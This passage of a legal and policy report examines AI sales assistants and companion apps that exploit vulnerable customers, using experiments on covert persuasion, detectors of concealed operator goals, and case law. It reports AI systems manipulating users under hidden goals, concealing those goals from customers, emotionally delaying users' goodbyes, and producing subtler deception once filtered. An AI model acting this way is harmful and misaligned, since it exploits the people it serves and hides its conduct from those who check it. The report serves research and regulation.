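An operator choosing a supplier would therefore have to test the particular model with its own sales instructions. Jiang and colleagues recommend that developers add such tests to their safety checks. Operators can run them too, because the method needs only a set of paired messages and access to the assistant. An operator that had not run them would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the behaviour.

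### What a transcript can prove

A regulator or a consumer group investigating a complaint usually starts with the conversation and cannot see the system prompt. Jiang and colleagues tested how much an investigator can learn from the conversation alone. They trained small language models to classify replies, using examples from the open models, then tested these detectors on new scenarios and on replies from the six closed models.

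The best detector distinguished exploitation from ordinary sales talk with 79% accuracy when it read only the assistant's reply, and 83% when it also read the customer's message. Guessing would score 50%. Larger general-purpose models not specifically trained for the task reached at most 62%, so an investigator cannot rely on asking a chatbot whether a transcript shows exploitation.

The customer's side of the conversation matters more than the gap between 79% and 83% suggests. The researchers took replies that counted as exploitative in answer to one customer message but not in answer to a paired message. A detector given only the reply could do no better than chance on these, while one given both sides was right 96% of the time. A complainant who saves only the assistant's replies may therefore lack the evidence that they were exploitative.

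Even the best detector would be weak evidence in a single case. When 9% of replies were exploitative, a more realistic share, about a third of its alarms were false and it missed about a third of the exploitative replies. It also did worst with the customers the law most aims to protect, missing about 30% of exploitative replies to those who were short of money, compared with 3% to 10% for those who said money was not an issue. The researchers suggest this is because a kind reply to someone in trouble also mentions the trouble, so comfort and pressure use many of the same words. Such a tool is better suited to picking out conversations for a person to read.

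Establishing who is responsible is harder. Models sometimes push the unsuitable option without being given a sales goal, so an exploitative reply alone does not implicate the operator. When the operator stated its goal openly in the system prompt, replies tended to show it, and a detector could tell in 88% of a small sample that a goal lay behind them. When the operator also told the assistant to keep the goal hidden, the detector's accuracy fell to 58%. Two human annotators scored 56% and 66% on the same replies. The exploitation itself stayed just as easy to detect, so concealment mainly hid the operator's part in it.

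Jiang and colleagues improved their detector by retraining it on several kinds of instruction, including concealed goals. Given two replies, the retrained detector picked the one with the concealed goal 84% of the time on the closed models, up from 53%. It did noticeably worse on methods of concealment that were not in its training data, and a real operator is unlikely to supply examples in advance.

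An investigator could also test the live assistant with pairs of messages, as a mystery shopper would. In the table's invented figures, the assistant used the poorer customer's finances in 20% of replies and the richer customer's in 8%, which would be good evidence of unequal treatment. Showing that the sales goal caused the difference would also require figures for the assistant without that goal, and only the operator or someone with power over it can remove the instruction and run the test again.

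How much this matters depends on the legal test. A claim based on effect requires proof of the exploitative advice and its consequences, and transcripts can provide much of the evidence of the advice. A claim based on purpose requires the system prompt, so it depends on an authority or court with the power to demand that prompt. A written order to hide the goal from customers would then count against the operator, because it would be hard to explain innocently. Jiang and colleagues propose that the platforms hosting these assistants require operators to register their commercial goals, so that an investigator could look them up.

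### Whether people take the advice

These results all describe what assistants wrote in single exchanges with invented customers. An enforcer would usually also have to show that the advice was likely to change a consumer's decision.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants rated four options, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns and rated the options again. In the financial scenarios, the options were fitness trackers, weight-loss medicines or online clothes shops. One option was the best fit, and the others were bad in different ways, such as a product that might not exist or a cheap one with a costly subscription. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting one of the bad options.

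With the manipulative advisers, participants switched to a bad option in about 60% of financial decisions. With a neutral adviser, they did so in either 28% or 36%, because the paper's results section and abstract give different figures. Jiang and colleagues cite a later version of the study, in which a hidden objective raised the odds of choosing the inferior option five- to eightfold. Most participants still found the manipulative advisers helpful.

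Giving the adviser a list of proven psychological tactics made little difference, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough. This slightly overstates the result, because even their simpler adviser knew each participant's personality traits and had instructions to consider the vulnerabilities that go with them. An operator that only asked for sales would not have included those instructions.

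*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a cleaner test, made up of nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro after it had been given a covert goal and told to use manipulative techniques. Others talked to the same model when it had the covert goal but was told not to deceive. A third group read cards that argued for one side. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small real bonus on their choice.

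Both versions of the model changed more people's minds about the funds than the cards did, and both got more people to stake their bonus. The version with instructions to manipulate did not do significantly better on either measure than the version with only a goal. The results did not carry over to health. When participants chose between food supplements, the model with only a goal was no more persuasive than the cards. The comparison with cards also has a weakness, because a conversation may persuade people more than a card for legitimate reasons.

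The researchers also counted manipulative techniques in the public policy experiments. These appeared in 30% of replies when the model was told to use them and in 9% when it was given only a goal, yet both versions were about equally persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. A transcript full of guilt trips may therefore be good evidence of bad conduct but weak evidence that the user was persuaded. A polite conversation may still have been very persuasive.

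### Shopping with a label on the advice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book from a Kindle catalogue to receive afterwards. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a conventional search page put the sponsored books near the top, 22% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot placed them first but described them neutrally, 27% did. When the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose them, 61% did, with no significant differences among the five models tested.

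Disclosure is the usual legal remedy for hidden advertising, but it had little effect here. With a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% of people still chose one, which was not a statistically significant drop. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people (41%), but only 15% of participants noticed any bias. This matters for the American unfairness test because people cannot reasonably avoid steering they do not notice.

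It is less clear that these readers suffered an injury. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the rest. When offered a dollar in place of their book, people who had been steered kept the book about as often as the others. After learning what had happened, about 5% of them changed their minds and took the money. Salvi and colleagues have shown that a chatbot can redirect a purchase, but the buyer suffers a loss only if the product is unsuitable, as in the voucher example.

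### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

A commercial goal can also be to keep users in an app longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps that offer users an artificial friend or partner. A language model playing the user chatted briefly with each companion, said goodbye, and recorded the reply, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, the companions tried to keep the user there by emotional means in 37% of their replies, for example by complaining that the user was leaving too soon or by acting hurt. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to promote wellbeing, never did this.

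The researchers tested whether such answers work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the companion replied with a friendly farewell, people stayed 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. When it said that it wanted to tell them one more thing first, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four other tactics, including pretending to physically hold the user back, had smaller effects. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the companion hinted that it had more to say. Anger helped explain the extra messages but not the extra time, and enjoyment explained neither. Three quarters of the people who carried on and whose conversations the researchers read said again that they wanted to leave.

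In another experiment, people read these farewells and rated the company behind them. Most objected strongly to clingy or coercive messages. Hinting that there was more to say was the most effective tactic, but it made people no more likely than a neutral goodbye did to think the company deserved a lawsuit. A regulator that waits for complaints would probably hear about the clumsier tactics first. De Freitas (2026), in a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, adds that curiosity had less effect on people who perceived an intent to manipulate them.

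Like a customer's transcript, the test of the apps cannot show what caused the behavior. De Freitas and colleagues note that most of these companies earn more when users stay longer, and they see Flourish's clean record as a sign that business aims shape the product. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company wrote an instruction to delay goodbyes, the model learned to do it from engagement data, or the model was playing a needy character. On some of the apps, users write the characters themselves.

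### Whether vulnerable people are more affected

None of these experiments established that vulnerable people are easier to manipulate. Sabour and colleagues came closest, finding that people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a bad financial option. Unemployed participants also seemed more likely to switch, but that result could be due to chance. Both findings were correlations among many traits, in a group from which the researchers had excluded people with mental or physical health conditions.

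The other experiments were not designed to answer the question. Akbulut and colleagues leave the exploitation of vulnerable groups to future work. Salvi and colleagues compared ways of selling and different models, and their participants were people who read a lot. De Freitas and colleagues did not compare lonely users with others, though they did test whether knowing the companion longer made people easier to keep from leaving. Five minutes of conversation had the same effect as fifteen, but both are too short to show much about someone who has confided in a companion for months.

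The gap exists largely because few ethics review boards would let researchers manipulate people in a crisis. It does not matter for some legal purposes, because if an assistant with a hidden goal can sway ordinary adults, an enforcer in the EU may be able to use the average-consumer test without raising vulnerability. It matters more in a case like the voucher, where an average customer might well see through the advice. The enforcer would then have to argue that someone under financial strain is more likely to follow it, and so far no experiment on people has tested that directly.

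## Lending in the United States: unconscionable contracts and abusive practices

The models in Jiang and colleagues' experiment exploited financial strain more than any other weakness. American law on exploiting people who are short of money developed largely around credit. Judges first relied on contract law, and Congress later wrote a standard for consumer finance that covers a lender's conduct as well as its contracts.

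### The furniture store that knew its customer's income

Ora Lee Williams, who was raising seven children in Washington, D.C., bought household goods on instalments from the Walker-Thomas Furniture Company between 1957 and 1962. The store's printed contract called each sale a lease, so the store owned the goods until the customer had finished paying. An obscure clause also spread every payment across all the goods on which the customer still owed money. If a customer owed $10 on a bed and $90 on a sofa, a $10 payment that could have cleared the debt on the bed would instead put $1 toward the bed and $9 toward the sofa. She wouldn't own the bed until she had also paid for the sofa and anything else she bought on instalments from the store in the meantime.

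By April 1962 Williams had reduced her balance to $164. The store then sold her a stereo for $514.95. It had good reason to know she could not afford it, because the back of the contract listed her social worker's name and her income, a government stipend of $218 a month. She soon stopped paying, and the store went to court to take back everything she had bought since December 1957.

Two lower courts ruled for the store, although one condemned its conduct and asked Congress to change the law. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia disagreed. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co*, Wright (1965) held for the majority that courts may refuse to enforce a contract that was unconscionable when the parties made it. Under his test, the buyer must have lacked a meaningful choice, for example because of weak bargaining power, poor education or fine print. Lawyers now call this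 procedural unconscionability. The terms must also unreasonably favour the seller, which is now called substantive unconscionability.

The appeals court sent the case back without deciding whether Williams's contract failed this test, because the trial court had made no findings on the point. A judge applying the test can consider whether the store knew about the buyer's income, but the test does not require that knowledge, so a store that had never asked could also lose.

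Judge Danaher, dissenting, thought Williams had fully understood her situation. He asked whether the public should supervise how people spend relief money, and pointed out that shops that sell to risky customers set their prices to cover the risk. The paternalism objection is stronger here than against rules on sales tactics, because a store that cannot use such a clause may stop offering credit to people like Williams.

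### When the harm is in the conversation

Walker-Thomas used a printed form, so a judge could read the clause and see what was wrong with it. An AI assistant could cause harm even when the contract has ordinary terms, for example by recommending the airline's voucher to someone who needed the cash. Wright's definition requires both one-sided terms and a lack of choice. Some courts accept less of one when there is more of the other, but a customer who was pressured into an ordinary contract still has a weak case.

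Courts also judge unconscionability as of the time the contract was made, so pressure on an existing borrower matters only if it produces a new agreement. Someone whom an assistant has talked out of going to hospital may have signed nothing. The usual remedy is to refuse to enforce the contract or the offending term, which helps a buyer whom the store is suing but does not punish the store.

Adaptive assistants also make it harder for courts to help many customers at once. Stedronsky, in an older law review note, argued that American commercial law gave courts a framework for examining standard-form contracts, instead of only remedying wrongs case by case. That works when thousands of people have signed the same clause. But an adaptive assistant may treat each customer differently, and then a ruling about one conversation would be little help in judging the next.

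Australian law applies unconscionability to business conduct more broadly, and Florida has included an unconscionability count in a lawsuit over a chatbot.

### The abusive standard

Congress took a different approach after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Mortgage lenders had been selling their loans to investors, so they could profit from a loan even if the borrower was bound to default. Sheila Bair, who chaired the agency that insures American bank deposits, had told Congress in 2007 that unfairness could be too restrictive a standard and suggested adding the word "abusive". The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a ban on abusive practices in consumer finance and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to enforce the ban.

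Under 12 U.S.C. 5531(d), which FindLaw reproduces, a practice is abusive if it does any one of four things. The cases in the table come from the CFPB's 2023 *Policy Statement on Abusive Acts or Practices* and are allegations or settlements, not rulings after a trial. The examples of AI assistants are hypothetical.

| What makes a practice abusive | A case the CFPB cited | How an assistant might do it |
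|---|---|---|
| It materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition | A cheque-cashing company had staff count money over the receipt, which hid the fee | It changes the subject when a borrower asks what the loan will cost |
| It takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's lack of understanding of material risks, costs or conditions | A debt-relief company took fees from people who were very unlikely to be able to complete its programme | It offers a paid extension to borrowers who seem to think it is free |
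| It takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's inability to protect their interests | A company charged fees on prepaid cards that people leaving prison had to accept | It presses a new loan on someone who has said they cannot repay the old one |
| It takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on the firm to act in their interests | A debt-settlement company promised to work only for its customers but gave priority to debts owed to its affiliates | It presents itself as a financial coach and recommends whatever earns the lender most |

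Unlike unfairness, abusiveness does not require proof that the injury was substantial, that consumers could not have avoided it, or that it outweighed the benefits. This would matter in cases like Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, where the chatbot steered people effectively but the buyers lost little. But the federal standard covers only consumer financial products and services, so it would not apply to a bookshop. Much of the argument in a real case would be about the word "unreasonable", which the Act does not define.

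### Whether taking advantage requires intent

The definition does not mention intent, knowledge or recklessness. In its 2023 statement, the CFPB said that an enforcer could prove material interference by showing that the firm intended to impede understanding, that impeded understanding was the natural consequence of its conduct, or that its conduct actually kept consumers from understanding. Intent was useful evidence but not a requirement.

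The statement was less explicit about unreasonable advantage. It adopted a dictionary definition of taking advantage, "to make use of for one's own benefit", which a federal court in Indiana had quoted in 2015 in the CFPB's case against the for-profit college company ITT. It added that a firm often acts unreasonably if it benefits from consumers' bad outcomes or is indifferent to them. A lender that rewards its assistant for selling loans and never checks who is buying them can fairly be called indifferent.

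Two other parts of the statement are relevant to learned targeting. The CFPB said a practice could be abusive towards some consumers even if most understood the product, so a lender could not defend itself by pointing to the 98% whom its assistant treated properly. It also suggested asking whether the firm would have gained the same benefit if the customer had not been at a disadvantage. Paired messages like those Jiang and colleagues used could help answer this question.

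A defendant could reply that, in ordinary speech, taking advantage means noticing a weakness and using it. Few people would say that a faulty vending machine takes advantage of anyone. Fair warning is also a problem if a firm can break the law through behavior its software learned without anyone noticing. Lenders have long complained that the standard is vague. Pizzolato, in *CFPB issues policy on ‘abusive’ practices*, quotes an industry lawyer, Michael Benoit, who said the CFPB had struggled for a decade to define "abusive" and to distinguish it from "unfair" and "deceptive". In 2020 the agency issued a policy of focusing on conduct whose harm to consumers outweighed its benefits, but it rescinded the policy the following year.

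Other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act support the reading that a practice can be abusive without intent. Congress wrote "knowingly or recklessly" into the provision on people who help someone else break the law, but left those words out of the definition of abusive. It also made the maximum daily penalty depend on state of mind. Before adjustment for inflation, the maximum is $5,000 for any violation, $25,000 for a reckless one and $1 million for a knowing one. The lowest tier would make little sense if every violation had to be deliberate. A lender whose assistant learned to exploit people could therefore be liable without having intended it, but might pay a much smaller penalty than a lender that acted knowingly.

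The CFPB withdrew its 2023 statement on abusiveness in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the agency gave general reasons. It now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, and it was cutting back enforcement anyway. The agency objected that many of the documents went beyond the statutes, but it did not identify any error in the statement on abusiveness. The statement was never binding, and its withdrawal did not change the Act's wording. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has advised consumers' lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

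The same notice withdrew guidance on digital intermediaries that steer people towards particular financial products, and on explaining credit refusals based on complex algorithms. It also withdrew a bulletin on how production incentives, such as sales targets, can harm consumers. A reward used to train software is much like a sales target, so that bulletin may have been the closest American lenders had to official advice on learned targeting.

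### ACE Cash Express and the loan cycle

One of the CFPB's early abusiveness cases, against the Texas payday lender ACE Cash Express, shows that the standard can be effective when there is plenty of evidence. Payday loans are small, expensive loans due in about two weeks. Many of ACE's borrowers could not repay on time and paid further fees to extend or renew their loans.

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2014) covers ACE's debt collection between March 2011 and September 2012. Collectors phoned borrowers excessively, at home and at work, and told other people about their debts. They threatened lawsuits and prosecutions, although ACE did not sue people for non-payment or refer them for prosecution. One collector told a borrower that the outside agencies that would take over the debt could act without limits.

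ACE's training manuals told collectors to "create a sense of urgency". One manual for new employees contained a diagram called "The Loan Process". In the diagram, a customer applies for a loan, ACE approves it, and the customer spends the money and can't repay. ACE then asks for payment or offers to refinance or extend the loan. When the customer still doesn't pay, the account goes to collection, and an arrow leads back to the loan application.

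Some collectors followed the diagram and suggested that people in default pay off the loan and take out another, with new fees. If a borrower said they could not afford it, the collector pointed to ACE's original approval as proof that they could. The CFPB found that this took unreasonable advantage of borrowers' inability to protect their interests. It classified the excessive calls and disclosures as unfair and the false threats as deceptive.

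ACE agreed to pay $5 million in redress and a $5 million penalty. Eligible borrowers could claim back everything they had paid during the period plus 1.3%, or a proportionate share if the claims exceeded $5 million. The order also required ACE to record and monitor its collection calls and barred its collectors from suggesting that delinquent borrowers pay off a loan and then take out a new one.

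The company admitted no wrongdoing, and no court tested these findings. ACE Cash Express (2014) said the accounting firm Deloitte had reviewed a random sample of calls and found that more than 96% met the relevant standards. It also said that, among borrowers whose debts had spent over 90 days in collections, only 0.5% borrowed again within two days of paying off the old loan.

These figures are some evidence that the worst conduct was not routine, but they are consistent with a lot of it. ACE made millions of calls a year, and even 3% of those would be tens of thousands. The re-borrowing figure excludes everyone whose loan had been in collections for 90 days or less. A lender's adaptive assistant could treat a small group of borrowers very badly while the averages looked equally reassuring, as the experiment by Williams and colleagues showed.

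### If a model had written the script

Suppose ACE had used an assistant to collect its debts and trained it to bring in as much money as possible, with no manual and no instruction to frighten anyone. Suppose the assistant then learned that people worried about prosecution pay, and that some of them borrow again.

The findings of deception would still hold, because a false threat of prosecution is just as likely to mislead the borrower when software makes it. The unfairness findings would mostly hold too, because repeated calls do the same damage whoever makes them. Some of ACE's human collectors kept calling people after learning they had the wrong number. If an assistant had made those calls, perhaps no employee would have known about the mistake, but unfairness does not require knowledge.

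The abusiveness finding would be harder to prove without the diagram, which is strong evidence that ACE expected borrowers to go through the cycle. The diagram also helped to show that the calls were a company practice and not the work of a few bad employees. Account records would still show that the borrowers could not repay and that ACE earned fees from their new loans.

If the reward in training counted fees from new loans to people already in default, the reward formula would be nearly as damaging as the diagram. If it counted only repayments, the case would depend more on transcripts, re-borrowing rates and whether ACE had looked at either. The 2023 statement's point about indifference would have helped here, but an enforcer would now have to persuade a court of it from the words of the Act. Failing to notice the problem would probably not help ACE much. The 2014 order recorded that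 ACE's monitoring had not prevented, identified or corrected misconduct by some of its outside collectors, and ACE was still liable for that misconduct.

A lender can forbid its staff to suggest new loans and discipline those who do. Banning that suggestion in an AI assistant would probably not be enough unless the lender also changed the reward used to train it. When Williams and colleagues filtered out false booking confirmations, their model produced subtler deception instead.

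### Who enforces the standard now

The CFPB sued ACE again in July 2022. It alleged that the company had collected at least $240 million in re-borrowing fees since 2014 from delinquent borrowers who may have been eligible for free repayment plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Dismisses Additional Cases in Trump’s Enforcement Retreat* (2025). The agency dropped the case on 30 April 2025. The CFPB's case page, *Populus Financial Group, Inc., d/b/a ACE Cash Express, Inc*, records that the dismissal was with prejudice, so the agency cannot bring the same claims again.

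This was part of a general retreat under the Trump administration. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *From heavy hand to light touch* counts 27 enforcement actions in 2024 and one under the new leadership in 2025. The CFPB's *2025 enforcement lookback* gives priority to actual fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses, and rules out novel legal theories and cases based on "the perception that consumers made 'wrong' choices". These criteria would be hard to meet in a case over an assistant that talked borrowers into bad loans, even if the conduct clearly fell within the statute.

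The CFPB's own account is more positive. In June 2026, Elie Greenbaum, an adviser to its director, called the enforcement agenda "robust" and said the agency preferred clear rules to making policy through enforcement, according to the Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB policy update* (2026). The agency may soon propose a rule clarifying "unfair, deceptive, or abusive". The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB releases 2026 regulatory agenda detailing planned rulemakings* (2026) lists early work on it, planned for November 2026. If the definition required intent, the federal standard would no longer cover most cases of learned targeting, though lenders could then challenge fewer cases as unpredictable.

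Outsiders will also find it harder to spot patterns of harm. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that the CFPB said in August 2026 it would stop publishing consumers' descriptions of their complaints. Those descriptions would have been one of the few public records of borrowers' bad experiences with AI assistants.

State attorneys general can fill some of the gap, because the Dodd-Frank Act lets them enforce its ban on abusive practices whatever the CFPB's priorities are. States' own consumer statutes are often narrower. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) note in *Algorithmic UDAP* that few of them explicitly prohibit abusive conduct.

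New York's FAIR Business Practices Act, signed in December 2025 and in effect since February 2026, added unfair and abusive practices to a general consumer statute that had covered only deception. Its definition of abusive closely follows the one in federal consumer finance law but applies to all products and services. A hotel chain whose assistant pressed vouchers on guests who were short of money could therefore be held to much the same standard as a payday lender. An airline might be exempt, because federal law bars states from regulating airlines' prices and services. Only the attorney general can enforce the new prohibitions, so a customer who sues still has to prove deception.

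Government action on AI in American lending has mostly concerned discrimination. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender can be liable for a neutral-looking policy that disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, after alleging that it had failed to test its AI underwriting model for unequal effects on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The federal government has been moving away from this form of liability, and the CFPB's revised rule on disparate impact in lending was due to take effect in July 2026.

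In any case, discrimination law would fail to protect many of the people an assistant might exploit. Federal credit law protects applicants whose income comes from public assistance, as Williams's did, but being in debt or in distress is not a protected characteristic. Gillis and colleagues argue that the abusive standard may reach algorithmic harms that disparate impact does not. An assistant that pressed every desperate borrower equally hard, whatever their race or sex, would cause this kind of harm.

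## Lending and sales in Australia: when a business system is unconscionable

American judges usually apply unconscionability to one contract at a time, but in Australia a regulator can challenge the way a whole business works. Section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law forbids businesses that supply goods or services from engaging in conduct that is, "in all the circumstances", unconscionable, and a nearly identical section of another Act covers financial services. Under subsection (4)(b), the ban can apply to a "system of conduct or pattern of behaviour" even if nobody has identified a particular person who suffered from it (Federal Register of Legislation, 2011).

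In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), Justice Gordon of the High Court of Australia described a system as an internal method of working, and a pattern as a repetition of events that outsiders can observe. The evidence can include staff scripts, pay criteria and the default settings of automated programs, as well as patterns of harm to a class of customers. A regulator investigating an AI assistant could therefore use the company's reward formula and figures showing that customers in distress got worse advice, without finding a customer who remembers the conversation. The word "pattern" may matter most when an assistant has learned to target certain customers, because there might be no internal plan to discover.

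Under the Act, a court deciding whether conduct was unconscionable must ignore circumstances that were not reasonably foreseeable at the time. It may consider those that were, so a company's failure to foresee something obvious can count against it. The Act does not define "unconscionable", but section 22 lists matters for judges to weigh where relevant, such as bargaining power, unfair tactics, good faith and whether the customer could understand the documents.

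The regulator also has to prove that a system exists. In *Unique International College Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2018), a case about another college, the Federal Court of Australia's appeal judges found the evidence insufficient. A few shocking transcripts from an AI assistant might also be insufficient, but the regulator could draw a proper sample from the assistant's logs.

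### A storekeeper who held his customers' bank cards

Lindsay Kobelt ran a general store in Mintabie, a remote settlement in South Australia. Almost all his customers were Anangu, Aboriginal people from communities nearby, and most were poor and had little education. He sold them food, fuel and used cars on a form of credit called book-up. The customer gave him a bank card and its PIN, and on payday he withdrew all or nearly all the money in the account, often before the customer could reach it. At least half went towards the debt. He let customers spend some of the rest on goods, usually in amounts of $100 to $200, and sometimes refused to sell them sweets or chips. (Amounts in this section are in Australian dollars.)

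Book-up customers paid an average of $5,600 for a car, about $1,000 more than cash customers, and Kobelt did not tell them that the difference was a charge for credit. His records were barely legible. The financial regulator, ASIC, based its case on his dealings with 117 customers, and the trial judge found that he had exploited their poverty and lack of financial knowledge to tie them to his store.

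An appeal court disagreed, and the High Court of Australia upheld its decision by four votes to three in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Kobelt* (2019). Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Bell, two of the majority, accepted that the customers were vulnerable but not that Kobelt had taken unconscientious advantage of them. The customers understood the basics of book-up and had agreed to it. They could stop it by cancelling their cards, and when some did, Kobelt almost never pursued the debt. An anthropologist gave evidence that the customers valued book-up, partly because it made food money last until the next payday and protected them from relatives' demands for cash.

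ASIC argued that this reasoning treated the customers' vulnerability as an excuse, when that vulnerability was why they had accepted such terms. The three dissenting judges saw a system that exploited people who could not read or count well, charging them credit prices of up to three times market value.

There was little dispute that Kobelt knew of his customers' weakness, because he knew most of them and their finances. His case shows that a firm can know of a weakness, profit from it and still win. The majority relied on the fact that his customers were content. That reasoning would also help the maker of an assistant trained on ratings, since the users whom Williams and colleagues' model harmed were the ones who rated it highly. But Kobelt's customers knew that he was emptying their accounts, whereas someone using an adaptive assistant cannot tell that other people get better advice.

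Kobelt's case left it unclear whether the statute always requires a vulnerable victim, because ASIC had argued the case on the basis that it did. In 2021 the full Federal Court decided in the Quantum Housing case that it does not. Healy and Sands (2021), in *Full Federal Court clarifies law on statutory unconscionable conduct*, explain that a court instead asks whether the conduct departed seriously from acceptable norms of business behaviour. An enforcer could therefore challenge an assistant that manipulates ordinary people, without showing that they were vulnerable beforehand.

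### A lender that avoided finding out

In *Stubbings v Jams 2* (2022), the High Court considered lenders who had set up their business to avoid learning about their borrowers. Jeffrey Stubbings had no job or regular income, but he owned two mortgaged houses and wanted to buy another property. The lenders' law firm dealt with him through an intermediary and arranged loans based on the value of the property, without asking how he would pay the interest. The loans went to a company he controlled that had no assets, and Stubbings guaranteed them. The lenders also obtained certificates saying a lawyer and an accountant had advised him independently. He soon defaulted and stood to lose his houses.

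The trial judge found that the lenders' solicitor had deliberately avoided asking about Stubbings's circumstances, and ruled in Stubbings's favour. An appeal court overturned that decision, but the High Court restored it. The certificates did not protect the lenders, because a judge could regard them as a way to make a loan that was bound to end badly look proper.

The main judgment relied on the older, judge-made doctrine of unconscionable conduct, which requires more knowledge on the stronger party's part than the statute does. Kakavas, a gambler who sued a casino, lost on that point in 2013. Even so, the lenders could not avoid liability by deliberately ignoring what they had good reason to suspect.

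A company that stored its assistant's conversations and told staff never to analyse how distressed customers fared would be in a similar position, at least if it already suspected a problem. But a company that had never thought about learned targeting would not be deliberately avoiding knowledge of it. The enforcer would then have to rely on the statute and show that the company should have foreseen the targeting.

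### The college that dropped its safeguards

Captain Cook College sold online diplomas costing up to $20,000. The government paid the fees as a loan, which students had to repay with a 20% loan fee once they earned enough. Students who withdrew from a unit within two weeks of its start owed nothing for it. The college recruited mainly through agents, who earned a 20% commission on the fee if the student stayed past that deadline. Some agents offered students free laptops or answered the entry questions for them.

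The college had two safeguards against this. Its own staff phoned applicants about 48 hours after they applied, when the agent would not be there, to check that they understood the debt and could manage the course. Staff also withdrew students who did not take part online and could not be reached. As of May 2015, about half of new students were leaving or being removed before they owed anything.

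The agents disliked these checks and took their recruits elsewhere, so in September 2015 the college dropped both. From then on, the agent made the call while sitting with the applicant. The judgment gives figures for roughly ten months before the change and three months after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Enrolments that lasted past the first deadline | 806 | 6,032 |
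| Share of those who never logged in | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Share of those who completed no part of the course | 81.9% | 98.9% |
| Fees the college kept for people who never logged in | $2.0 million | $46.1 million |

The college argued that it had only increased a risk, and that its conduct could not be unconscionable unless it had intended its agents to misbehave. All seven High Court judges rejected its appeal. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot held that a court can consider a foreseeable increase in undetected misconduct even if the company did not intend any. They added that "risk" was too mild a word, because the college knew that agents were already signing up people who did not understand the debt.

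That knowledge makes the college a much easier case than an assistant that learned to exploit people without anyone noticing. An audit of a partner's online campus, which did not withdraw inactive students, had shown that 85% of students still enrolled after the deadline never logged in. One of the college's managers had warned the chief executive to keep the checks. The nearest AI equivalent would be a company that found its assistant pressing loans on desperate people, added a filter to stop it, and removed the filter when sales fell.

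The trial judge also said that "the situation would have been quite different" if the college had tried to protect students and misjudged how to do it. That remark would help a developer whose safeguards failed despite an honest effort, as the filters in Williams and colleagues' experiment did. It would help much less if the developer learned of the failure and kept the money, since the college went on claiming fees for these students until September 2016, nine months after it stopped enrolling new ones.

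The court also held Blake Wills, the parent company's chief operating officer, liable for taking part in the conduct. Wills did not have to know that the conduct was unconscionable in law, only the facts that made it so. An individual must actually know those facts or deliberately avoid learning them, so an executive who had no idea that an assistant was targeting anyone would not be liable, even if the company was. In 2025 the Federal Court imposed what Sprintlaw's *Selected cases* calls substantial penalties on the college, its parent and a senior executive.

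### Sales commissions at Optus

Optus, Australia's second-largest mobile phone company, admitted that between 2019 and 2023 its sales staff exploited customers who had a mental disability, spoke little English or had very little money. Many of these customers were First Nations people from remote communities. Staff pressed them to buy phones and contracts they did not want, told some that goods were free, and sold services to people who lived where Optus had no coverage. Some staff manipulated credit checks so that customers could borrow more.

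In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Optus Mobile Pty Limited* (2025), the Federal Court of Australia ordered Optus to pay a $100 million penalty. The court's declarations cover 24 individual customers, at least 363 accounts at two stores in the Darwin area, and debts from the Mount Isa store. Senior managers knew of an internal finding that 82 contracts at Mount Isa appeared to be fraudulent, but Optus still sold debts from such contracts or sent them to collectors.

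According to the declarations, Optus "knew or ought to have known" that the 24 customers were vulnerable, and knew or should increasingly have realised that its controls were inadequate. An enforcer would want to rely on "ought to have known", which is constructive knowledge, against a company that had never examined its AI assistant. But the declarations have limited value as a precedent, because Optus agreed to them and no judge had to decide whether constructive knowledge would have been enough.

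Optus also admitted that its commissions "had the potential to incentivise inappropriate sales conduct". It promised new rules for staff in the stores it runs itself:

- Nobody earns commission in a month when the store misses its targets for customer service and compliance.
- Optus holds back sales commission for three months after the sale.
- If a salesperson has sold improperly, Optus deducts three times the commission on that sale from their future commissions. Their manager loses the same amount.
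- In the Northern Territory, staff earn incentives only for customer service and compliance, and none for sales.

A commission is a lot like a training reward. Both reward a result however it is achieved, so both encourage anything that produces sales, including pressure on people who cannot refuse. Engineers could copy most of the new rules. They could count a sale only if the customer had not complained or defaulted after three months, and subtract three times its value if the sale turned out to be improper.

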